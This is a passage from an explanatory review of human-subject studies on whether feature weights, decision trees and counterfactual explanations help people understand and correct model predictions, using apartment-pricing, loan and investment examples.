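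Each participant saw weights, rules (the decision tree) or a random mix of the two. They made 40 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. They then tried 40 times to change the AI's answer, without feedback. The explanation was visible in some of the roughly 27,000 trials and hidden in the others. The table shows the significant differences between weights and rules, as percentages of successful trials.

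| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushrooms, explanation in view | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| Predicting wines, explanation hidden | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| Flipping the answer for wines | 43.6 | 26.8 |

Rules did better on mushrooms partly because that data has more nonlinear relationships, which a decision tree can handle. Weights did better on wines, where the relationships are closer to linear. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference in how often people flipped the answer.

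When people could see an explanation in the form of rules, their accuracy rose from 63.9 to 78.7 percent on mushrooms and from 63.9 to 74.8 percent on wines. Seeing an explanation in the form of weights made no significant difference on either.

Rawshan and colleagues take this to mean that people can memorize weights easily and so don't need to look at them. One student in the think-aloud sessions claimed to remember all the weights, but another had forgotten all except the first. The result would also look the same if many people had ignored the weights even when they could see them.

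Several details suggest that people didn't use the numbers much. The experimenters chose the cases so that the sum of the weighted features agreed with the AI 90 percent of the time. Anyone who memorized the weights and did the arithmetic correctly should have scored about 90 percent, far above the actual averages. Some participants saw three weights and others saw six, which should matter a great deal to someone doing sums, but the difference had no significant effect. The tutorial also suggested the shortcut of focusing on the features that usually contribute most and checking whether their bars were very long or short.

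People probably did learn something from the weights. The weights and rules groups received the same feedback, but the weights group predicted wines better by more than 8 percentage points when the explanations were hidden. Trying to recall a flowchart may have made the rules group worse, but the weights group may well have memorized the signs and roughly which features mattered, though not the numbers. The experiment had no group that received feedback without an explanation, which would have helped to settle the question. The paper also reports pairwise differences only when they meet a strict standard of significance (p < .005), so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from seeing the weights.

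Nobody asked the 340 participants how they had reached their answers. Rawshan and colleagues inferred this by fitting the simulation to each person's responses. The simulated user learns to choose the strategy with the best trade-off between accuracy and time:

value = probability of success − cost of time × expected time

In the simulation, reading a number takes one second and each calculation takes two. According to the simulation, people mostly used signs and bars on wines and rough calculation on mushrooms. On wines, simulated users were right 73.3 percent of the time with signs and bars and 48.1 percent with rough calculation. On mushrooms, rough calculation was more accurate, at 62.7 percent compared with 52.8 percent for signs and bars.

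The simulation's average accuracy closely matched that of real people across 12 conditions (a correlation of 0.91 for predictions and 0.72 for flipping answers). But the experimenters had fitted it to the same people, and a simulation with other strategies might match just as well. Rough calculation also did no better than guessing on wines, which is strange given how often the weights agreed with the AI. The simulated users rarely chose it there, so the estimate of its accuracy may be unreliable. The think-aloud sessions are better evidence that these strategies exist, though they can't show how common each is among the general public.

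The simulation helps explain why people so often failed to flip the answer. The AI was a small neural network, and the weights came from a linear model that imitated it. On mushrooms, simulated users who worked backwards from the weights flipped the linear model's answer 69.5 percent of the time, but the AI's answer only 48.9 percent of the time. The instructions to change the feature as little as possible probably made this worse, because a change that barely crosses the linear model's threshold can easily fall short of the AI's. A lender whose actual model is linear would not have this problem. In the simulation, repeating an earlier change was the least successful strategy, and on wines it worked less than a quarter of the time.

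### Reading too much into an explanation

A refused applicant usually gets one explanation of one decision, and can't practise on 40 cases first. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to this with 200 people in the UK, 79 percent of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read about a home health system that used measurements such as glucose, body mass index (BMI) and blood pressure to predict whether someone's risk of a disease was high or low.

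Half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic model and half of a decision tree. Everyone saw four explanations, each for a different disease and a different patient:

- the model itself, which for the logistic model meant its equation and a table of coefficients
- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map showing how one patient's prediction would change with two of the features
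- a counterfactual sentence giving the smallest change to two features that would change the prediction

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the importance chart for the logistic model showed that glucose mattered most, but not whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants should therefore have answered "cannot infer" when asked whether higher BMI and insulin would raise it.

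| Explanation | Correct about what it showed (percent) | Recognized what it didn't show (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Map for two features | 85 | about 24 |
| Importance chart | 68 | about 20 |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53 | 39 |
| The model itself | 50 | about 27 |

(The three approximate figures follow from the paper's regression coefficients.)

People understood the map and the importance chart best, but most also drew conclusions that these explanations didn't support. Many assumed that the two features on the map were the most influential of the seven, when they were just the two the experimenters had chosen to display. Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also easy to misinterpret.

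The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The counterfactual sentence left people significantly more aware of what they didn't know than the other three explanations did. But the model itself was among the hardest to understand, and people read too much into it nearly as often as they did with the two charts. The differences between the model and the charts in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The statements also varied between explanations, so some may have been harder.

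The results for questions about the model itself are the most relevant to coefficients. Xuan and colleagues gave some participants the logistic model's coefficients and asked whether lowering glucose and BMI would lower the predicted risk or, in another version, raise it. To answer, they just had to notice that both weights were positive. Only about half of participants answered correctly, with almost the same share for the logistic model and the decision tree. Guessing at random among the three options would give the right answer a third of the time.

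They could not settle one statement, that raising blood pressure and BMI would lower the predicted risk. One of these features raises the predicted risk and the other lowers it, so the answer depends on how much each one rises, and a reader who looks only at the signs of the weights cannot combine the two effects. Participants in a study by Rawshan and colleagues two years later seem to have coped better with weights, but they had passed a comprehension check and practised with feedback.

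People who misread the explanations were often sure of themselves. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and when the explanation did answer a question, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. But when the importance chart or the model itself didn't answer a question, people who made up an answer were more confident than people who recognized that they couldn't tell. A lender therefore can't rely on customers' own word that they have understood a list of weights.

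### Would better number skills help?

Numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers, should make multiplying and adding easier, but people also need other information to know how many entries a dictionary should have or whether 0.04 is a large weight. Neither Rawshan and colleagues nor Xuan and colleagues measured numeracy directly, though Xuan and colleagues recorded education, technical background and graph literacy, which are related to it.

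More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement. On the four statements that participants could judge from the explanations, people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged slightly more correct answers than everyone else (2.74 compared with 2.46). Technical background had no significant effect on whether people noticed what an explanation left out. Unexpectedly, people who scored higher on a four-question graph literacy test did slightly worse on the same four statements, though the correlation was weak. Xuan and colleagues give no convincing reason for this, and the result may not hold in another sample.

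Professional training doesn't prevent these mistakes either. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists using charts that resemble a list of weights. Some saw SHAP values, and others saw the contributions from an additive model. The models predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company after planting several common errors in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, as analysts sometimes do when a value is missing. This made the predictions jump at age 38. Only 4 of the 11 noticed that something was wrong. Another participant described the effect of being 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems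 but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience about what the charts' axes meant. For charts explaining a single prediction, the closest match to the loan model's contribution column, 5.6 percent described the score axis accurately, 16.4 percent gave a correct but incomplete description, and 23.4 percent only repeated the axis title. The remaining 54.6 percent did not understand it. Many who got it wrong mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true answers. Some people may have understood more than they wrote down, so the 5.6 percent is probably too low. But all the respondents worked with such models and had access to a tutorial.

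One participant in the first study knew roughly what log-odds were but not what SHAP values were, and trusted the chart anyway: "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Lay users are even less able to check a chart from a lender or a hospital, and may be just as willing to assume that the numbers are meaningful.

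In the survey, the researchers also showed some participants false charts, swapping the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and about two-thirds considered the model ready for use.

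People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Interviews that Okeson and colleagues published a year later suggest that the display can cause some of this caution, because developers became less certain when they saw several rankings of the same features instead of one.

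## Does seeing the coefficients improve people's decisions?

People who misread a list of coefficients might still make better decisions with it, perhaps because it reminds them which features matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They pre-registered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting any data. Everyone who had a model saw the same predicted prices for the same apartments, but only some saw the coefficients behind them. Any difference in their decisions should therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

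### How the apartment experiments worked

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York City. Participants saw eight facts about each: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the square footage, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. Some participants had the help of a linear model that used only two of these:

price = −260,000 + 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet

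For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000. Other participants had a model that used all eight features. The researchers gave it the same intercept and the same coefficients for bathrooms and square feet, and fitted only the other six. They chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

About half the people given each model could see its coefficients. The rest knew which features it used but not how it combined them. A fifth group had no model.

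In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones, the last two with odd layouts. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

In some respects the task favored visible coefficients, because they were in dollars and the instructions explained in plain English that each bathroom was worth $350,000. A loan applicant shown coefficients in log-odds would find them much harder to interpret.

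### Ordinary apartments

The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars. The average selling price was about 1,200.

| Model | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
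| Eight features, coefficients hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | | | 331 |

People could predict the model's output much more easily when they saw its two coefficients. But their average error was still $132,000, which is large for such a simple calculation. Someone who did it correctly would have been off by at most $50,000, and only because of rounding.

People who saw the model's eight coefficients were worse at predicting its output than the other three groups combined, and their average error was higher even than that of people who had the same model with its coefficients hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, but they found the same result when they repeated the experiment.

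Having a model helped people price the apartments, but seeing its coefficients did not. People without a model were off by $331,000 on average, while people with one were off by $232,000 to $248,000, depending on the version. The four versions did not differ significantly overall. In a later check, people who saw eight coefficients did slightly worse than those with the other versions, but the largest gap between any two versions was about 1 percent of the average price.

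Everyone would have done better by copying the model's price. The model's average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000, calculated from the figures in the paper's appendix. Most groups got roughly two-thirds of the available improvement and lost the rest by adjusting the model's price.

People did not follow the two-feature model with visible coefficients significantly more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones, though the researchers had predicted they would. The average deviations from the models' predictions were $155,000 and $151,000. People who saw the two coefficients did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

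The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people. The researchers recruited 750 new participants and divided all the prices by ten to bring them close to typical US prices. The results were very similar. People who saw two coefficients had an average simulation error of $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups, and again they followed the model no more closely. This time their extra confidence in the model was not statistically significant.

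### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

Copying the model is a bad idea when it is badly wrong, as it was for the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers had invented this apartment and given it only one bedroom. The two-feature model prices it as follows:

−260,000 + 350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 = 1,516,000

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so two more bathrooms add $700,000 without adding any space. Real apartments with extra bathrooms usually have extra bedrooms too, but the model cannot account for the ratio between them. The apartment is invented, so it has no true price, but few buyers would pay nearly twice as much for two more bathrooms.

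People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not. The table shows the average estimates, in thousands of dollars, for the three experiments in which the researchers found this difference.

| Experiment | Features | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two | 1,480 | 1,360 |
| First | Eight | 1,380 | 1,250 |
| Second (prices divided by ten) | Two | 146 | 132 |
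| Second (prices divided by ten) | Eight | 136 | 122 |
| Fourth, without a warning | Two | 1,430 | 1,320 |
| Fourth, with a warning | Two | 1,270 | 1,270 |

In the first experiment, people who were shown the model's two coefficients accepted its price almost unchanged. The researchers had not predicted this. They had thought that people who could see how the model worked would be better at catching its mistakes. They made the result a formal hypothesis for the second experiment, where it held again.

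The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million. People without a model came closer to the selling price than people with one. Among people with a model, those who saw the coefficients made larger errors.

The harm did not appear in the third experiment. The 1,000 new participants first priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their prices. Participants who saw the coefficients were about as good at correcting the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment as those who didn't, but no better.

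The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a message that pointed out the odd apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model's price less. With the message, estimates in both groups were lower, at $1.27 million. The result was similar for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The model's price was $1.14 million, and without the message people estimated $1.03 million with visible coefficients and $0.92 million with hidden ones. With the message, the estimates were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, and the difference was no longer significant.

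### Overload, anchoring or persuasion?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. One is information overload. People with a screen full of numbers may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while their guess about the model's price was still on the screen. Those who saw two coefficients guessed the model's price more accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, they had a higher number in front of them. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was their own earlier estimate.

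Anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and the gap between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't was still $110,000, compared with $120,000 for the same model in the first experiment. Anchoring on the model's price may still have affected every group with a model, since they could all see that price. This would explain why they all priced the odd apartments higher than people without a model did.

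The researchers' evidence for overload is indirect. The warning helped, as one would expect if people had overlooked the layout, and so did asking people to price each apartment before they saw the model. But the gap was hardly any larger with eight coefficients than with two, even though eight are much more to take in. It was $130,000 with eight and $120,000 with two in the first experiment, and $14,000 with both in the second. Nobody tracked where participants looked or asked them what they had noticed.

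The coefficients may also have persuaded people that the price was reasonable. Someone who has just read that each bathroom is worth $350,000 could notice that the apartment has three bathrooms and conclude that it must be expensive. A warning would help this person too, by suggesting that the usual rule might not apply. We can't tell from the four experiments whether this or overload explains the results, but they do provide good evidence that visible coefficients can make a model's errors harder to correct, and that a simple warning can prevent this. However, a lender or a hospital could only give such a warning if it could detect unusual cases.

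### Do people rely more on a model they can see?

The third experiment also measured weight of advice, where 1 means fully adopting the model's price. The researchers again compared two visible coefficients with eight hidden ones and found no significant difference (0.64 and 0.60). Calling the model a "human expert" had no significant effect either (0.61).

This comparison changes two things at once, the number of features and whether people can see the coefficients. A cleaner test in the paper's appendix compares everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who had a model but didn't see them. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients ended up about $12,000 further from the model's price on ordinary apartments. But in the third, they ended up about $12,000 closer to it, and their weight of advice was higher, at 0.64 compared with about 0.58. All of these differences are statistically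 significant.

The researchers had not pre-registered this test, and the effects are small, but they suggest that "no effect on reliance" is slightly too simple. Seeing the coefficients may make people rely on a model a little more or a little less depending on the procedure, such as whether they have already committed to a price of their own.

The researchers also mention that the negative coefficient for total rooms in the eight-feature model may have put people off. It was negative because the number of rooms is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but participants may have thought that a model which lowers the price for an extra room must be wrong. The negative weight on breakfast in the diabetes example raises the same problem, and a lender who publishes a full list of coefficients could easily run into it.

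### Editing a review to change the model's answer

Coefficients were more useful in an experiment where people had to change the model's output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60 percent of the time, while the models were right almost 90 percent of the time. One model was a logistic regression with a coefficient for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural network for language.

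The 173 participants first guessed the model's answer for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. For instance, they could replace "my husband and I" with "we", but could not add that the staff was unfriendly. The screen showed the model's new confidence after every edit. In practice rounds, some participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most according to the coefficients or another explanation. A test round without highlights followed every two practice rounds.

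| Logistic regression | No explanation | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the model's answer (percent) | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| Practice: drop in confidence (points) | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Practice: answers flipped (percent) | 8.2 | 36.7 |
| Test: drop in confidence (points) | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Test: answers flipped (percent) | 15.0 | 16.0 |

People flipped the answer more than four times as often when they could see the coefficients. Most of this advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. The difference in flipped answers was then not significant, and the extra 3-point drop in confidence was borderline. The paper's text describes this drop as significant at the 5 percent level, but the results table marks it as significant only at the 10 percent level, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

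The clearest lasting benefit came from showing people a short list of heavily weighted words. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group the 20 words with the largest weights for each answer, along with highlights based on the same weights. In test rounds, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 points for people who had seen no explanation, and flipped 31.6 percent of its answers, compared with 12.4 percent. Highlights from LIME, which approximates BERT separately for each review, did not help. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

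None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the model's answer, even for the logistic regression. A review contains dozens of words, and nobody can add up dozens of weights from memory. Participants also had to guess before the highlights appeared. These differences may explain why the result seems to conflict with the apartment experiments. Arora and colleagues think editing is easier because a person needs to know only a few influential words, not how all the words combine.

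The features were also easier to compare than those in the loan model because they were all words, and a reader could go straight to the one with the strongest highlight. People could also test changes, making 7.5 edits per review on average and seeing the effect of each one. The participants who tried to flip answers for wines and mushrooms had no such feedback and usually failed. A refused applicant who gets a single letter is in a similar position.

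### Judging which model is better

A lender's manager might look at the coefficients of two models to decide which one to buy. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether novices can make a similar choice. The 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw bar charts of feature weights for two models that predict Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. They had to choose the model that would be more accurate in the real world. The right answer was the New York model, because the test listings were all from New York.

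Some participants saw the coefficients of ridge or lasso regressions, which are linear models with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Others saw SHAP values for a more complex model, and a control group saw random numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Bars shown | 19 numeric features | Eight more features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1 | 46.7 |
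| Lasso coefficients | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP values | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Random bars contain no information, so 60.2 percent looks too high. Dinu and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that the screen also showed how far each model was from the true price of one example listing. The instructions told people not to choose on this basis alone, but someone who did would have been right on five of the ten examples in the first column and six of the ten in the second, almost exactly what the control group scored.

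By that standard, real coefficients were about 5 points better than random numbers in the first column. In the second, ridge coefficients were 13.5 points worse than random numbers and lasso coefficients 6 points worse. The bars may have distracted some participants from the errors, which were the more useful clue. SHAP values did better than random numbers in both columns, but by only 3 points in the first. The number of bars, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect.

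The task was difficult because recognizing the New York model from its weights requires knowing what makes a New York listing expensive. But anyone who uses coefficients to judge whether a model is sound needs this kind of knowledge. Dinu and colleagues argue that people's ability to predict a model's output may therefore be a poor guide to whether an explanation is useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people could do this more easily when the model had few features.

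### Financial advice

The participants in the studies described so far had little to lose. Researchers can study explanations with real clients and real money through robo-advisers, which are websites that recommend investments automatically. According to *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (2023), European law already requires companies that recommend a life insurance plan to explain the recommendation in terms of the client's characteristics, so that the client can make a "fully informed decision".

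*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomized trial on the website of a leading French robo-adviser. Clients filled in a questionnaire about their finances, and an algorithm gave them a risk score from 2 (mostly capital-protected funds) to 10 (all stocks). Half the clients also saw a bar chart of how much factors such as investment horizon and attitude to risk counted in the score. All clients could then accept the recommended portfolio or choose another.

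Over 105 days, clients signed 4,645 contracts. Those who saw the chart accepted the recommendation 55.26 percent of the time, compared with 54.63 percent for those who didn't. With a sample this large, the chart is unlikely to have raised acceptance by more than about 4 percentage points. It also had no significant effect on how far clients moved from the recommended score or how often they opened the page with the alternatives. Clients on phones had 37 percent higher odds of accepting than clients on computers, but people chose their own devices, so the phone may not have been the cause.

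The trial has some weaknesses as a test of coefficients. Each client saw the average weights for everyone with the same score, not a breakdown of their own score. The chart may also have confused people, because the length of the bar for investment horizon showed its importance, but the ends of the scale were labeled "short-term" and "long-term". A client could easily have read a long bar as a long horizon. The researchers did not pre-register the study. They also analyzed only clients who signed a contract, so they could not have detected whether the chart put people off signing up.

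Many clients also seem to have decided beforehand. Most of those who rejected the recommendation chose a riskier portfolio, often going straight to the one with only stocks. An explanation of the score gave them no reason to change their plans.

An earlier study, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), had more encouraging results. People ran a lemonade stand in a game played for real money and could take an AI's advice. They followed the advice less after it failed, but the drop was substantially smaller among those who had seen explanations based on features or on the AI's accuracy. People who had seen explanations were also willing to pay more for the advice.

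This is good for a company that sells advice, but not necessarily for the customer. If the failure was bad luck, people were right to stay with the AI, but if it was a sign of a bad model, the explanation kept them following it for longer. Acceptance was also the main outcome in the French trial, and neither study can show whether explanations led people to better investments.

### Averages across many studies

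*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between answers, such as whether a review was genuine. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) People who saw both an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so the average person with help would do better than about 70 percent of people without it. Most of the benefit came from the prediction. Adding an explanation to the prediction improved performance by just 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person who saw both would do better than about 54 percent of those who saw only the prediction.

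Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomization. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the high-risk studies but only 0.05 in the low-risk ones, which was not significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

The result matches the apartment experiments, where the AI's prediction also helped a lot and the explanation added little. Haag's analysis would not have included those experiments, because their participants predicted a price instead of choosing between answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reported the same pattern for visual reasoning problems. The AI's prediction was the main source of improvement, and the researchers found no significant differences among the kinds of extra information they added.

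These averages are weak evidence about coefficients in particular, partly because Haag's category of feature-based explanations also includes heatmaps on images. Haag also left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output, to make the remaining studies easier to compare. This is sensible for a meta-analysis of decisions, but it excludes the task for which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found coefficients most useful.

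### Questions about the model and questions about the world

Coefficients seem to help people answer questions whose answers depend only on the model. People can use them to predict the model's output if there are only a few and the units are familiar. They can also use them to find a change that will affect the output, if they can see the coefficients while they work. The evidence for both is reasonably good, but it comes from a handful of experiments, and the benefit disappeared when people had to use eight coefficients at once.

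The studies found little or no benefit from seeing the coefficients when people had to predict what an apartment would sell for, judge which of two models was more accurate, or decide how much risk an investor should take. These are questions about the world, but the coefficients describe how the model uses its features. People who already have the model's prediction gain nothing from being able to calculate it themselves.

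Coefficients could still help indirectly, by teaching people what matters. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations may improve people's own judgement by directing their attention to the relevant features and showing them how to use them. A small pilot study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggests that this learning happens. After seeing the two-feature model with its coefficients, people began to make estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction for the next apartment. This should make them more accurate on ordinary apartments, since the model is better than they are. But they would also learn the model's mistakes, such as valuing a third bathroom in a tiny apartment at $350,000.

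A loan officer who saw the invented lender's coefficients could more easily work out why an applicant scored −1. The officer would also need to notice obvious errors, such as a 24-year-old applicant claiming 20 years in the current job, which adds 2 points to the score. The apartment experiments suggest that the coefficients would not help the officer spot the error, and that without a warning they could make the officer more likely to miss it.

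## What does a counterfactual tell a person that a weight does not?

With the lender's coefficients, a refused loan applicant can work out what would have changed the decision, but only by calculating their score, finding how far it is from the threshold and dividing that gap by a feature's coefficient. A counterfactual explanation gives them the result.

### From weights to counterfactuals

When one feature of a linear model changes, the score changes by the coefficient times the size of the change. To reach the threshold, this has to equal the gap between the threshold and the current score, so

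needed change = (threshold − score) / coefficient

The refused applicant scores −1 and the threshold is 0, so the gap is 1 point whichever feature changes.

| Feature | Coefficient | Needed change | Enough for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand dollars a year) | +0.04 | +25 | Yes, at $70,000 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −1.25 | No, there is only one to remove |
| Years in current job | +0.1 | +10 | Yes, at 12 years |
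| Card balance (percent of limit) | −0.02 | −50 | Yes, at 10 percent |

The feature with the largest coefficient therefore can't reverse the decision by itself, while the one with the smallest can.

The formula uses the applicant's score and the threshold, and a list of coefficients contains neither. With the same coefficient of 0.04, an applicant who scored −0.2 would need to earn only $5,000 more. If the lender wanted a 90 percent chance of repayment instead of 50 percent, the threshold would be 2.2, and the applicant in the table would need to earn about $80,000 more.

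The choice of units no longer affects the answer, because the formula gives $25,000 whether the lender records income in dollars or in thousands of dollars. The answer is also in dollars, years or percent of a card limit, so the applicant doesn't have to think about log-odds.

Changing several features can also close the gap if their effects on the score add up to it. With no missed payment and a card balance of 50 percent instead of 60, the applicant gains 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 point, which is just enough.

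Much of this advantage depends on giving a number. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared counterfactuals such as "if you had asked for a lower amount" with causal explanations such as "because you asked for a high amount". Neither wording specifies how much lower the amount had to be. A counterfactual without a number reveals little more than the sign of the coefficient and that the feature could have changed the decision.

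### Do weights explain decisions?

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance weights such as SHAP values are poorly suited to explaining decisions. A feature can have a large effect on a score without affecting the decision, and two decisions with the same weights can take different changes to reverse. They propose instead explaining a decision with a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are moved to reference values, such as their averages, but not when only some of them are.

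One of their examples has three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C

The system acts if the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22, and the SHAP values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C looks the most important, but it never affects the decision. If A or B is 1, the score is high enough without C, and if both are 0, C adds nothing. The system stops acting only if both A and B change to 0.

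This can't happen in a linear model, because the example relies on multiplying C by the other features. In a linear model, if moving one feature to its reference value reverses a refusal, so does moving any feature that lowered the score more. Another of their examples, in which a feature with a SHAP value of zero can change the decision, also depends on interactions between features.

But the other half of their argument does apply to linear models. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refused anyone with more than a 23 percent chance of default. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and income change. Changing either one to its average would have reversed the refusal. SHAP, applied to the decision instead of the score, gave each a value of 0.5. If the threshold had been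 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have had to change both, but the SHAP values would still have been 0.5 each.

The invented lender's model behaves in the same way. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant loses 0.6 points for income, 0.6 for card balance, 0.4 for missed payments and 0.4 for years in the job. The applicant is 1 point short of approval, so they would have to reach the average on two features. Any two would be enough except missed payments and years in the job, which add up to only 0.8. If the lender lowered its threshold to −0.5, reaching the average on either income or card balance would be enough, although the four contributions would not change.

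An applicant with the full table of contributions and the threshold could work all of this out. So for a linear model, a list of weights is incomplete, but the lender could complete it with two more numbers. For a model with interactions like those in the example, no list with one number per feature would be enough.

This kind of counterfactual also has a baseline problem, because someone has to choose the reference values. In the Lending Club study, all four refused applicants had asked for much more than the average loan. But when the researchers used the values expected for approved applicants with similar characteristics, the loan amounts looked normal and low income became the main reason for refusal. One applicant's income was $9,065 below the average but $32,568 below the expected value.

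### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues don't need reference values, because they search for the smallest change that produces the desired output. For a person with features x, a computer looks for the alternative x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the alternative, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the person and the alternative. The computer increases λ, which penalizes missing the desired output, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

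To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up the absolute changes, rather than their squares, tends to produce a counterfactual that changes only one or two features.

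The reason is easy to see in a linear model, where each feature must change by a fixed distance to add one point to the score. The shortest route is to change the feature that needs the least distance until it reaches its limit. This example divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, given earlier, because the MAD for missed payments would be zero if most applicants had missed none. For the refused applicant, another $25,000 of income is a distance of 25 / 25 = 1, while ten more years in the job or 50 points off the card balance would be a distance of 2. The search therefore picks income, which has the largest standardized coefficient.

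But in the town where incomes have a standard deviation of only $10,000, the same raise would count as a distance of 2.5. The nearest counterfactual would then be no missed payment and a card balance of 50 percent, at a distance of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Two more years in the job would work as well as the lower balance. The applicant and the scoring formula are the same, but the explanation changes because the other applicants' incomes vary less.

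Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income based on one lender's data and $10,000 based on a competitor's. They suggest measuring distance by the money, effort or time a change would take the applicant, but note that this differs from person to person.

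The nearest alternative can also be impossible. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With a cruder measure of distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −1. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Their preferred measure gave more sensible results, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". But for both of the black students in the example, the counterfactual changed their race to white. This is evidence that the model depends on race, but the students can't use it as advice.

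Researchers therefore usually add requirements to the search:

- **Few changes**, so that the explanation is short.
- **Feasibility**, so that it doesn't ask for something the person can't change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user set a cost for each feature and make it infinite for one such as sex.
- **Plausibility**, so that the alternative resembles a real case. Changes too small to see can make a model mislabel a photograph, apparently because the altered image is no longer quite like a real one.
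- **Diversity**, so that someone who can't use one option has others.

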